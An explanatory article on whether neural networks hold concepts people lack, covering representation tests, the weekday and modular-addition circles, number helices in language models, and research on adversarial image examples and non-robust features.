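# Machine concepts that people cannot interpret, and how to tell them from noise

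## What does it mean to say a machine has a concept that people lack?

A machine concept is a distinction that a trained computer model represents and uses, whether or not people have a word for it. Many of the machine concepts researchers have described are familiar, such as the mood of a sentence or the presence of a wheel in a photograph. Models may also rely on distinctions that no person has ever drawn. If they do, some of what they produce or respond to could look random to people but follow a regular rule. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained models arrive at their outputs, have mostly looked for concepts people already have. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes concepts that people lack as underexplored.

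The models in question are neural networks, which consist of many simple units, called neurons, stacked in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A training procedure sets the weights. It measures the errors in the network's predictions, adjusts the weights in the direction that should reduce those errors, and repeats this many times. Engineers choose the task and the data, but the distinctions the network uses come from training.

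### From numbers to concepts

A language model is a network that predicts the next piece of a text. When it processes an input, such as the word "Saturday", its neurons compute a long list of numbers called activations. "Monday" produces a different list. A representation is a pattern in the activations that reliably tracks something and affects what the model does next. For example, Engels and colleagues found a representation of the days of the week in which the days lie on a circle, which *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites among its examples.

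In an idealised version with only two activations, Monday is at the point (1, 0) and the other six days are spaced evenly round a circle of radius one, a seventh of a turn apart. Tuesday is then at about (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Both are 0.87 away from Monday, while Thursday is 1.95 away. The circle is part of the model's concept space, the arrangement of its representations, in which closer points represent things the model treats as more similar. The circle also makes it easy to add days. Rotating Saturday's point by two sevenths of a turn gives Monday, which is two days later. A plain scale from 1 to 7 would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends and would need an extra rule for getting from one to the other. When a model detects a single property of the input, such as that a sentence is in French, researchers call this a feature. They often model it as a direction in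 the activations, where being further along the direction means a stronger sign of French.

Finding a circle in the numbers does not show that the model uses it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several properties that people often conflate. An internal state may carry information about the world without that information being useful for the task, or without it being in a format that later stages could read. The signals that leave the retina, for instance, carry enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process them much further before any simple read-out could recover the answer. Even useful, readable information can have no effect on what the system does.

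*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts three tests for whether a model has a concept, taken from Jacqueline Harding's work on language models. The weekday circle can illustrate them. In the information test, a researcher trains a probe, a small separate program that reads activations, and checks whether it can recover the day. The use test requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the activations. The researcher erases the information about the day and checks whether the model gets worse at questions about dates. In the misrepresentation test, the researcher copies Saturday's pattern into the model while it processes "Monday" and checks whether it answers as if the text had read "Saturday".

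Some accounts do not require all three conditions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions similar to the first two but drops the misrepresentation requirement. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, also sets two conditions: the relevant part of the model must become active when instances of the concept appear, and removing or altering that part must change how the concept figures in the prediction. All of these accounts require evidence of use as well as correlation. This helps researchers study unfamiliar concepts because, as Pierucci and colleagues point out, they can locate a pattern, switch it on and off, and measure the consequences without being able to say what it stands for.

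A distinction counts as a machine concept only if the model uses it. Without that requirement, concepts that people lack would be trivial to find. Ten neurons that are each either on or off have 1,024 possible joint states, and there are 2<sup>1024</sup> ways to sort those states into two groups, a number with 309 digits. Each way is a distinction of a kind, but hardly any of them will match a human idea or matter to the network. Pierucci and colleagues regard most such partitions as arbitrary cuts, accidental correlations or noise.

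### The model's concepts and ours

Write M for the set of all the concepts that a particular model represents and uses. Write H for the members of M that people can interpret at present, and X for the remainder:

X = M \ H

Every machine concept then belongs to exactly one of H and X, and human concepts that the model lacks belong to neither. A machine has a concept that people lack exactly when X is not empty.

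The idea behind the letters is a few years old. In a 2022 talk at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, Been Kim argued that researchers should study AI systems as scientific objects and work towards a language for learning from them, according to the abstract in ICLR's *Beyond interpretability*. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) records that Kim used the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A diagram from Kim's work that year shows human and machine concepts as two overlapping regions, each with a part that the other lacks. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), by Schut and colleagues, reports a search for the machine-only part in the chess program AlphaZero.

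Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue from the claim that humans and machines have differing concepts, which they acknowledge is a premise. To make it plausible, they cite AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game against Lee, which startled expert players and which, they suggest, may reflect a general pattern that no human had thought of. But *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* lists other possible sources of superhuman play, including sheer computing power and new ways of reasoning over knowledge that people already have. We can't tell from a surprising move, even a brilliant one, which of these produced it.

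Some of the disagreement in this literature is about the word "concept". Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, reserves the word for what people can comprehend and calls everything else inside a network non-conceptual content. By that definition, a concept that people cannot interpret is a contradiction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* allows a concept to lack any natural human description, as long as it forms a coherent unit of information that the network can reuse. The broader definition seems preferable here because it leaves the question of which machine concepts people lack to be answered by experiment.

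The border of H is also blurrier than the notation implies, because a concept can be counted in H when it only roughly matches a human one. Räz gives the example of an image network that appears to have learned "airplane". The part of the picture that activates the network contains an airplane, but it also contains a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and the network may be responding to that. Hewitt and colleagues expect nearly every apparent match to be inexact in this way; a model's version of "sentiment", for example, probably differs from ours in systematic ways that the familiar label hides.

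### Three grades of unfamiliarity

People might add some concepts in X to H after a short lesson, but they may never be able to learn others. It helps to sort these concepts into three grades by how hard they are for people to learn.

People can learn concepts they have no word for. Russian speakers must choose between *goluboy*, a lighter blue, and *siniy*, a darker one, while English speakers can call both "blue". English has no single everyday word for either, but English speakers can still learn the difference. Some machine concepts seem to be similar. Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues, who want to invent new words for such cases, describe the concepts as "alien, but learnable". For Freiesleben, a concept counts as human once at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it,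 so "smartphone" was not a human concept a century ago. By the same rule, a machine's chess concept becomes a human concept as soon as one grandmaster can use it and explain it.

**Statable only at impractical length.** A correct description of the concept exists, but it is too long for anyone to use. Hewitt and colleagues grant that ordinary language may be able to describe any machine concept, if we accept long and cumbersome descriptions. Pierucci and colleagues note that in a network with finitely many states, one can in principle define any distinction by listing the states on each side of it. For 300 on-off neurons, that list would have about 10<sup>90</sup> entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The distinctions a network uses must have shorter descriptions, because the network's own weights are enough to compute them. But a large model has billions of weights,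 and researchers who have all of them still do not think they understand the model.

**Untranslatable.** Ayonrinde and Jaburi keep the term "alien concept" for machine concepts that people cannot adequately translate into human terms, even with effort and good explanations. This is much stricter than the sense of "alien" in the chess example. With better notation, memory aids or more time, people might understand a concept whose description is too long, but no such help would be enough for an alien concept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that few or no alien concepts are vital to how models behave, and they defer the arguments about whether any could be impossible to translate.

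Each grade requires much more evidence than the one before. A single successful chess lesson shows that X had something in it. It doesn't support the idea that anything is untranslatable, and if anything is slight evidence against it, since people could learn the concept.

### Noise depends on the reader

People tend to call a signal noise as though that were a fact about the signal alone. Four binary digits are enough to show that it isn't. Suppose that someone wants to send the message 1011, and that sender and receiver share a secret key, 0110, which they made by tossing a coin four times and will use only once. The sender compares message and key place by place, writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they agree:

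| | |
|---|---|
| Message | 1011 |
| Key | 0110 |
| Sent | 1101 |

An eavesdropper who intercepts 1101 learns nothing about the message. It might have been 1111, with the key 0010. It might have been 0000, with the key 1101. Each of the sixteen possible messages pairs with exactly one of the sixteen possible keys, and the coin makes all the keys equally likely. So whatever odds the eavesdropper gave to each message beforehand, the intercepted string supplies no reason to change them:

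P(message | 1101) = P(message)

No amount of computing power changes this. The receiver, who has the key, compares 1101 with it in the same way and gets back 1011. If all sixteen messages were equally likely beforehand, the string gives the receiver four bits of information about the message and gives a reader without the key none. A signal is therefore noise to an observer who can extract no information from it, though another observer might.

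A reader can also miss structure for lack of computing power. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss pseudorandom generators in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. These are programs that stretch a short secret seed into a long string of digits. Without the seed, no reader with a realistic amount of computing time can tell a strong generator's output from coin tosses, but a reader with unlimited time could find the structure by trying every seed. Whether the string counts as random depends on the reader's computing resources, so Finzi and colleagues measure the structure in data relative to an observer with a stated computing budget.

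According to Baker and colleagues, one could say that an encrypted file represents its contents only for those who have the key and the means to use it. Similarly, a trained model's weights can act as a key. An image that looks like static to a person, or a string of text that looks like typing errors, may contain regularities that the weights enable the model to detect.

The same example shows, though, how easy it is to claim hidden meaning. Someone who can choose the key *after* seeing 1101 can extract any message from it. The key 0010 gives 1111, for example, and 0101 gives 1000. Some possible reader could find meaning in any string, so claiming this about one string gives no information about it. The claim becomes interesting only when the reader is a particular model, with the weights it has after training, and someone can show that those weights do the decoding.

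### Correct by which standard?

People sometimes defend a strange output by saying that it is valid in the model's own domain. This means little unless they name the standard of correctness they are judging it by. That standard could be the model's score in training, the data, the facts, or what the user asked for, and an output can meet one of these while failing another.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a test of how often language models make things up, gives the example of a model asked about the latest Summer Olympics. The model's training text ends in September 2023, so it answers that the Games took place in Tokyo in 2021. For a user who asks in December 2024, after the Paris Games, this answer is wrong, but Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. If the user instead supplies a document stating that the 2024 Olympics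 took place on Mars, and asks where they took place *according to the document*, the answer "Paris" is true but does not meet the request.

A model might also answer "Cape Town", which contradicts both the data and the facts, since the city has never hosted the Summer Games. That answer could still earn a good training score if, for example, human raters at one stage of the training rewarded confident answers without looking them up. What counts as a good prediction depends on the scoring rule the designers choose. In Freiesleben's example of an animal classifier, one rule might treat mistaking a leopard for a cheetah as a smaller error than mistaking it for an elephant, while another penalises the two equally.

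Whether an output is correct does not show whether an unfamiliar concept lies behind it. A model could consistently use a concept from X and reach false conclusions, or reach a true answer by a route anyone could follow. Still, the training score differs from the other three standards because it alone acts directly on the weights. Data and facts shape a model's concepts only as far as the score rewards agreement with them, and the score does not measure whether a person could understand the result unless someone adds a term for that.

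## Why would training produce concepts unlike ours?

Training can preserve a distinction because it helps the network predict, whether or not anyone could put it into words. Networks might still end up with human concepts if only those concepts predicted well enough. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, say that much of the research on explaining AI assumes this, and they reject the assumption. They argue that some standard training techniques even work against tidy concepts. Dropout, for example, switches neurons off at random during training. A network that relies heavily on one neuron does badly when that neuron is off, so training tends to spread information over many neurons.

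The design of networks doesn't favour human concepts either. Mathematicians have proved that large enough networks can approximate a very broad class of functions to any desired accuracy. Pierucci and colleagues note that these theorems require the function to have properties such as continuity, but not that a person could understand it. The theorems only establish what networks could compute, however. Training might lead a network away from our concepts because of what goes into it and the limits it works under.

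### Different inputs and different limits

A model could learn concepts unlike ours because its input differs from what people perceive. An image network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, and its predictions can depend on differences between those numbers that are too small for people to see. A language model receives text as a list of whole numbers, each standing for a word or part of a word, called a token. Some models take in signals that no human sense delivers. Pierucci and colleagues give the example of an electronic nose, which records a smell as the changing response of an array of gas sensors. The useful distinctions in that signal may not match the ones our noses make, though this example doesn't show that a model has learned an unfamiliar concept.

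People also work under limits that machines need not share. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) traces much of human thinking to limited time, computing power and communication. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens of text. Speaking that many words at 150 a minute would take about 5,000 years. People have to learn from far less, and because each person has one brain of fixed size, they also have to break problems into manageable parts. *Less is More* (2025) likewise links our small working memory to codes that split information into small pieces.

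Griffiths illustrates this with the Rubik's cube. Any scrambled cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions come from a gigantic lookup table with little structure. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet and have stages such as finishing one side first. "One side finished" is a useful concept for a solver with a small memory, but looking up a solution doesn't require it. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* points out that a trained network, unlike a lookup table, has to model huge amounts of data with a finite set of weights, which forces it to find structure. But a network's limits are different from ours, so the structure that suits it may not suit us.

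Freiesleben and König observe that people share concepts partly because they have to talk to each other about the world, and that training has not put this constraint on networks. One layer of a network does have to pass information to the next, but the information only has to be in a format the next layer can use.

Different concepts may also earn the same training score. Suppose that every boat in a collection of photographs is on open water, and that no other picture contains water. A network that detects hulls and one that detects water will both get a perfect score. Freiesleben and König point out that simple classification tasks generally allow shortcuts like this, so a network can do without the abstract concept. They add that disabling a neuron that seems to stand for a bird's wings may hardly change a bird classifier's predictions. When several solutions score equally well, something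 else, such as the network's random starting weights, must determine which one it learns. Researchers have studied this in detail in a very small network that only does addition.

### A network that adds by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113. This is ordinary addition except that the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network was a one-layer transformer, a miniature version of the networks behind today's language models. It received the two numbers as arbitrary symbols, with no indication of their size or order.

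There are 12,769 possible pairs. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and kept the rest for testing. It soon answered the training pairs perfectly but failed on the others, which suggests it had memorised the answers. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. By then the network must have had some general method, because memorised answers would not help with new pairs.

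The method was not obvious from the weights. The first layer alone stores 128 disordered-looking values for each of the 113 numbers. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a sequence of values as a sum of regular waves and measures the strength of each. A wave of frequency 14 completes 14 cycles across the 113 numbers. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were strong in the first layer, and the later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

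Each of these key frequencies amounts to a way of placing the numbers on a circle. At frequency 14, going up by one means turning through 14/113 of a full circle, or about 44.6 degrees. The network adds two numbers by adding their angles. It holds each angle as a sine and a cosine, and combines them with identities from school trigonometry. Writing w for the size of the step:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

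It then gives every candidate answer c a score, which is close to a weighted sum, over the five frequencies, of

cos(w(a + b − c))

This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The weighted sum accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's actual scores.

To check whether the good fit was a coincidence, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's computation and measured the loss, which is lower when the network gives more probability to the right answers. The intact network had a loss of 0.00000024. Removing any one of the key frequencies from its output raised the loss considerably. Removing everything *except* the key frequencies lowered it by 70%, so the rest of the output was making the network slightly worse. They also erased the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines from the neurons to the output. This raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse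 than guessing at random among the 113 answers (4.73).

Four more networks with the same design, started from different random weights, learned the same method with different frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how this happens in a similar two-layer network. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, and during training it comes to be dominated by the one that started out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights. Larger differences are possible too. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the training settings led to a qualitatively different mechanism for the same task.

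### The same method by hand

Anyone can check the method on paper with 12 numbers instead of 113. The numbers 0 to 11 go round a circle, 30 degrees apart, like the hours on a clock. To add 9 and 5, we add their angles, 270 and 150 degrees, to get 420. Subtracting a full turn of 360 leaves 60 degrees, the angle for 2. This is correct, since 9 + 5 = 14, which is 2 more than 12.

Steps of 150 degrees put the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 at 0, 150, 300 and 90 degrees, so the order round the circle becomes 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1, 6, 11, 4, 9, 2, 7. The order looks scrambled, but sums still come out right because going up by one always means turning through the same angle. For example, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 30, which add up to 300, the position of 2. The only other requirement is that no two numbers share a position. Steps of 60 degrees would fail because 0 and 6 would land on the same spot. With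 113 numbers, any of the 56 frequencies would give each number its own position, because 113 is prime.

The small version also shows why a network would use several frequencies at once. For each candidate answer to 9 + 5, take the cosine of the angle between the candidate and the sum:

| Candidate answer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 30 degrees | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| Steps of 150 degrees | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
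| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With steps of 30 degrees alone, the right answer scores 1 and the wrong answer 3 scores 0.87. When we add the two rows, the right answer scores 2 and the next-highest score is 1, for the answer 4. The gap is even smaller with 113 numbers. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total is close to 0, while the right answer's total is 2.

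People have used the scrambled order before, in music theory. If we number the twelve notes of the keyboard upwards from C = 0, then 0, 5, 10, 3 becomes C, F, B flat, E flat, which is the circle of fifths read backwards. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) recovered a circle of fifths using only how often chords occur close together in 371 chorales by Bach.

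An unfamiliar method can be exact, and weights that look disordered may be carrying it out. This is not evidence of a concept beyond human reach, because rotation and cosines are old human ideas, and Nanda and colleagues could state the whole method in a few lines once they had the right coordinates. But finding those coordinates took a lot of manual work, even for a tiny network and a task the researchers understood completely. With a large model and a vaguer task, nobody knows in advance which transform to try.

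### Circles and curves in language models

Large language models do ordinary addition in a related way. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three models with 6 to 8 billion weights each and found that they represent numbers on a kind of helix. The helix combines a straight line of increasing numbers with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle of ten tracks the last digit, and the circle of two separates odd from even. To add two numbers, the models combine their helices into the helix of the sum. Erasing the helix from one model's activations damaged its addition about as much as erasing everything at that point in the network. The helix explained some other tasks less well, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the models may well represent more about numbers than the helix captures.

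*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, one of the same three models, answers "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. The model has a circle of months, but it doesn't find the answer by moving halfway round it. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from the month question into a plain addition problem, the model tended to output 14 (or sometimes 114). The same group of 28 neurons does the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, using circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

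Some regular patterns are even less useful. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number representations of every language model they examined, and also in counts of how often each number occurs in text. They then trained several kinds of network on the same data. A simple probe could recover a number's last digit from a transformer but did no better than chance on an LSTM, an older design, even though the LSTM had a stronger wave of period 10. Other differences between the numbers swamped the wave in the LSTM, so a Fourier transform alone would have wrongly suggested that the LSTM was better suited to arithmetic.

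Other representations are curves that don't close into a loop. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width. The model can't see the edge of the page as a person can. It receives only a list of tokens, so it has to work out how many characters the line already contains. It represents this count as a position on a curve that twists through six dimensions, and represents the width of the line on another curve. Parts of the network rotate one curve against the other so that they line up when the line is nearly full. When the researchers changed the position on the first curve, the model's predictions of line breaks changed too. The input and the format are unfamiliar to people, but the concept is a simple one, the number of characters in a line.

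Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes a curve on which a language model arranges words by the sound of their endings, from "door" through "car" to "wire". A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split activations into many features with few active at once, breaks this curve into more than twenty pieces. The automatic labels for these pieces look unrelated, and include words beginning with "Hor", statistical correlation and human evolution. In this case, too, people already had the concept, rhyme, but it was hard to recognize because the researchers' tool had split it up.

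### The pull of human language

These concepts are familiar because models learn them from human writing. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traced the circle of months to patterns in text. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The researchers proved that this regularity is enough to put the months on a circle in a simple model that learns only from how often words appear near each other. Historical years don't repeat, so they fall on an open curve. The circle of months remained even when the researchers removed every sentence in which two months occur together, because many other words are also associated with particular times of year.

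Human conventions also influence the arithmetic. The periods 2, 5 and 10 fit the decimal system, which people chose. The network that added modulo 113 had no human text to learn from, and its frequencies depended on the chance values of its starting weights.

After the first stage of training, developers train language models further on human instructions, preferences and evaluations. Pierucci and colleagues accept that this, together with the human text, should produce a large overlap between the models' concepts and ours. The further training also weakens the argument from communication, since a chatbot that nobody can understand will get poor ratings. But the ratings apply to the answer, not to the steps inside the network that produce it. Human text also contains regularities that its writers never thought about, such as the number of characters in a line, and training rewards a model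 for predicting those too.

It is hard to judge how much machine and human concepts overlap, because researchers have mostly looked for familiar concepts. Some kinds of training must also push networks towards human concepts more strongly than others. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. An image classifier may get only pictures and one label for each from people, and the label does not specify which properties of the picture the network should use.

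## Do image models use real patterns that people cannot see?

A change too small for people to notice can make an image classifier give a different answer. Researchers call a picture altered this way an adversarial example. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) give a typical case in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, deer and ship, and it classified 94.1% of new photographs correctly. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255. When the researchers changed each value by at most 3, choosing the changes to mislead the network, its accuracy fell to 3.7%.

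An attack like this keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to make a wrong answer more likely, whereas training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on fixed pictures. The attack changes the pixels in many small steps that together stay within the limit.

The changes look like faint static to people, but those that fool one network often fool others too, including networks with a different design that learned from different photographs. This suggests that the changes don't just exploit accidents in one network's weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that photographs contain real patterns that help to predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. On this account, networks learn these patterns because they improve the training score, and different networks learn similar ones.

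### Useful but fragile

To make this precise, Ilyas and colleagues treat a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after the worst change δ from a set Δ of permitted small changes:

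E[min<sub>δ∈Δ</sub> y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A feature that passes the first test but not the second is useful and non-robust, or fragile.

An invented example shows how a pattern can be real but invisible to people. Suppose each picture has 10,000 pixels, and every pixel is on average 0.02 brighter than mid-grey in pictures of cats and 0.02 darker in pictures of dogs. Each pixel also varies at random, independently of the others, with a standard deviation of 1. A guess based on one pixel is right 50.8% of the time. Averaging all the pixels cancels most of the random variation, reducing its standard deviation to 0.01, so a guess based on the average is right 97.7% of the time.

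Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.04, which is tiny compared with the random variation. Darkening a whole cat picture by that amount moves its average from about 0.02 to about −0.02, the typical average for a dog picture. For comparison, suppose the pictures also have one conspicuous marking, which is 1 brighter than mid-grey on cats and 1 darker on dogs, with the same random variation as a pixel.

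| | Correlation with label | After worst change | Accuracy | After worst change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all pixels | 0.89 | −0.89 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Conspicuous marking | 0.71 | 0.68 | 84.1% | 83.1% |

A network that could use only one of these features would score better in training with the fragile one, because ordinary training rewards only how well a feature correlates with the label on the unaltered pictures. The example also shows that people can understand a pattern they cannot see, since the difference in average brightness would be invisible to them but easy to understand.

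### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether real photographs contain patterns like this. On CIFAR-10 the experiment went as follows:

1. They trained a network on the ordinary photographs.
2. For each training photograph they picked a target class, and changed the pixels slightly until the network gave that class as its answer. A cat might become a "deer" for the network while still looking exactly like a cat to people.
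3. They relabelled the altered photograph with the target class, so the cat was now labelled "deer".
4. They trained a new network, from scratch, on the altered and relabelled photographs only.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

They picked the target classes at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, which would give all the cats, for example, the same wrong label. They also repeated the experiment on a restricted version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

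| Training photographs | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with fixed target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would be right 10% of the time. A person who learned from the photographs with fixed labels would do worse, because they would conclude that "deer" is the word for cats and get every cat in the test wrong. The new network was trained on the same photographs and misleading labels, yet it classified 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. It must have learned from the tiny changes, so the changes that pushed a cat towards "deer" must have had something in common with real photographs of deer.

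This surprised people because many researchers had treated adversarial examples as flukes, caused by the huge number of possible pictures or by chance patterns in the training data. If they were flukes of the first network, the second network should have learned nothing about ordinary photographs from them. Crawford and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with fixed labels.

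The explanation also fits the way adversarial examples transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the altered photographs with fixed labels. The designs that learned most from these photographs were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

### Leaks and bugs

The changes might have carried faint traces of ordinary, visible features. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that robust features could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in an experiment with random labels. Such traces are a less likely explanation when the labels follow a fixed rule, because the visible content of every photograph then points to the wrong answer much more strongly than the traces point to the right one.

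Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, raised a different objection by constructing adversarial examples that contain no useful pattern. He trained a target network and ten others of the same design, each from different random starting weights. He looked for changes to pictures that would push the target network towards a wrong class while keeping the other ten on the right one. The resulting pictures fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, but led a newly trained network to the same wrong answer only 0.8% of the time. Adversarial examples made in the usual way led a newly trained network to the same wrong answer 52.1% of the time.

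When Nakkiran ran the relabelling experiment with his own examples and a fixed rule, the new network labelled 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly. 75.9% of its answers matched the shifted labels, so it had learned the visible content with the wrong names. With the usual kind of examples, the network got 23.7% or 33.2% right, depending on how he measured the size of a change.

He also showed that a network can be easy to fool even when the data contain no fragile pattern. Each picture was all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. On a brightness scale from −1 to 1, a simple rule would still classify the pictures correctly after any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a large network trained until it had also learned nearly all the wrong labels was fooled by changes of 0.01.

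In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted these results. They had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer to other networks and that new networks learned nothing from them, as their own explanation predicts.

Crawford and colleagues measured how common each kind is. They attacked one network and showed the altered pictures to four others that differed only in their random starting weights. If the four barely changed their predictions, the researchers counted the example as a bug of the first network. With changes of at most 3 in each colour value, 39.6% of the successful attacks were bugs by their loosest threshold. With changes of up to 8, the figure was 0.2%. Attacks seem to exploit quirks of one network when only small changes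 are allowed, and mostly use patterns shared across networks when larger changes are allowed.

The two kinds of adversarial example also behave differently when the images are slightly cropped, rotated and recoloured, as is done in training. Ordinary ones kept their wrong label about 95% of the time, while those built to be bugs, by Nakkiran's method, went back to the right label about 86% of the time.

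### A narrow kind of usefulness

Even where the patterns are real, they may be useful for very little. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made training pictures that contained only the fragile features of their class, and trained networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. In the other three, which use no labels, a network learns either to match differently altered copies of the same picture, to fill in hidden patches, or to remove added noise. The researchers then measured how accurately a simple classifier could name the class from each network's activations, and divided that accuracy by the accuracy after the same training on natural pictures.

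On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.307 for fragile features and 0.791 for robust ones. The results that Ilyas and colleagues had reported for training with labels only correspond to ratios of 0.823 for fragile features and 0.854 for robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the networks had the same design. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts for one kind of training and not real features.

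A pattern that predicts the labels of new photographs is in those photographs, whether or not it helps a network fill in missing patches, so calling it "not real" goes too far. But the result makes fragile features look less like human concepts, which tend to be useful for many purposes. They are more like the presence of water in a collection where every boat happens to be afloat, which predicts the label "boat" in that collection.

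Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the relabelling experiment on five sets of small medical images. Networks that learned only from fragile features reached 59.24% accuracy on microscope images of tissue, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% at detecting pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%.

The researchers also used adversarial training, in which a network is trained on adversarial examples until it ignores most fragile features. On the tissue images, this lowered accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08%. When they blurred the test images, added noise or changed the contrast, average accuracy fell to 24.89% for the ordinary network but only to 45.78% for the adversarially trained one. So the fragile patterns added more than twelve percentage points of accuracy, but only when new images closely resembled the training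 images. A hospital with a different scanner might lose the benefit, although Mouton and colleagues tested only artificial distortions. Knowing what the patterns are would help, as it would for networks that recognise a patient's race from an X-ray.

### Interference between overlapping features

The relabelling experiment shows that the changes carry information about the class, but not that this information belongs to a feature people cannot see. Recent work suggests that an attack may instead combine many small effects on features that could each be familiar. This explanation depends on superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap.

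If each feature i has a direction v<sub>i</sub> and is present with strength a<sub>i</sub>, the network's reading of feature j is

a<sub>j</sub> + Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> a<sub>i</sub> (v<sub>i</sub> · v<sub>j</sub>)

The sum is interference from the other features, and it would be zero if all the directions were at right angles. It usually stays small because most features are absent from any one picture. But suppose 200 features each overlap with "deer" by 0.05, and an attacker activates each with a strength of only 0.1. The interference is 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1, the same reading as a fully present deer. The change would look like noise to people, because the 200 features may have nothing in common except their overlap with "deer".

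Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition, the representation of more features than a network has neurons, makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 neurons, more superposition generally made the networks easier to fool, and adversarial training reduced the superposition. In an ImageNet classifier, adversarial examples activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as ordinary photographs did, as measured with a sparse autoencoder. Gorton and Lewis could not directly change the superposition in a real network, so they could not measure how much of its vulnerability superposition causes.

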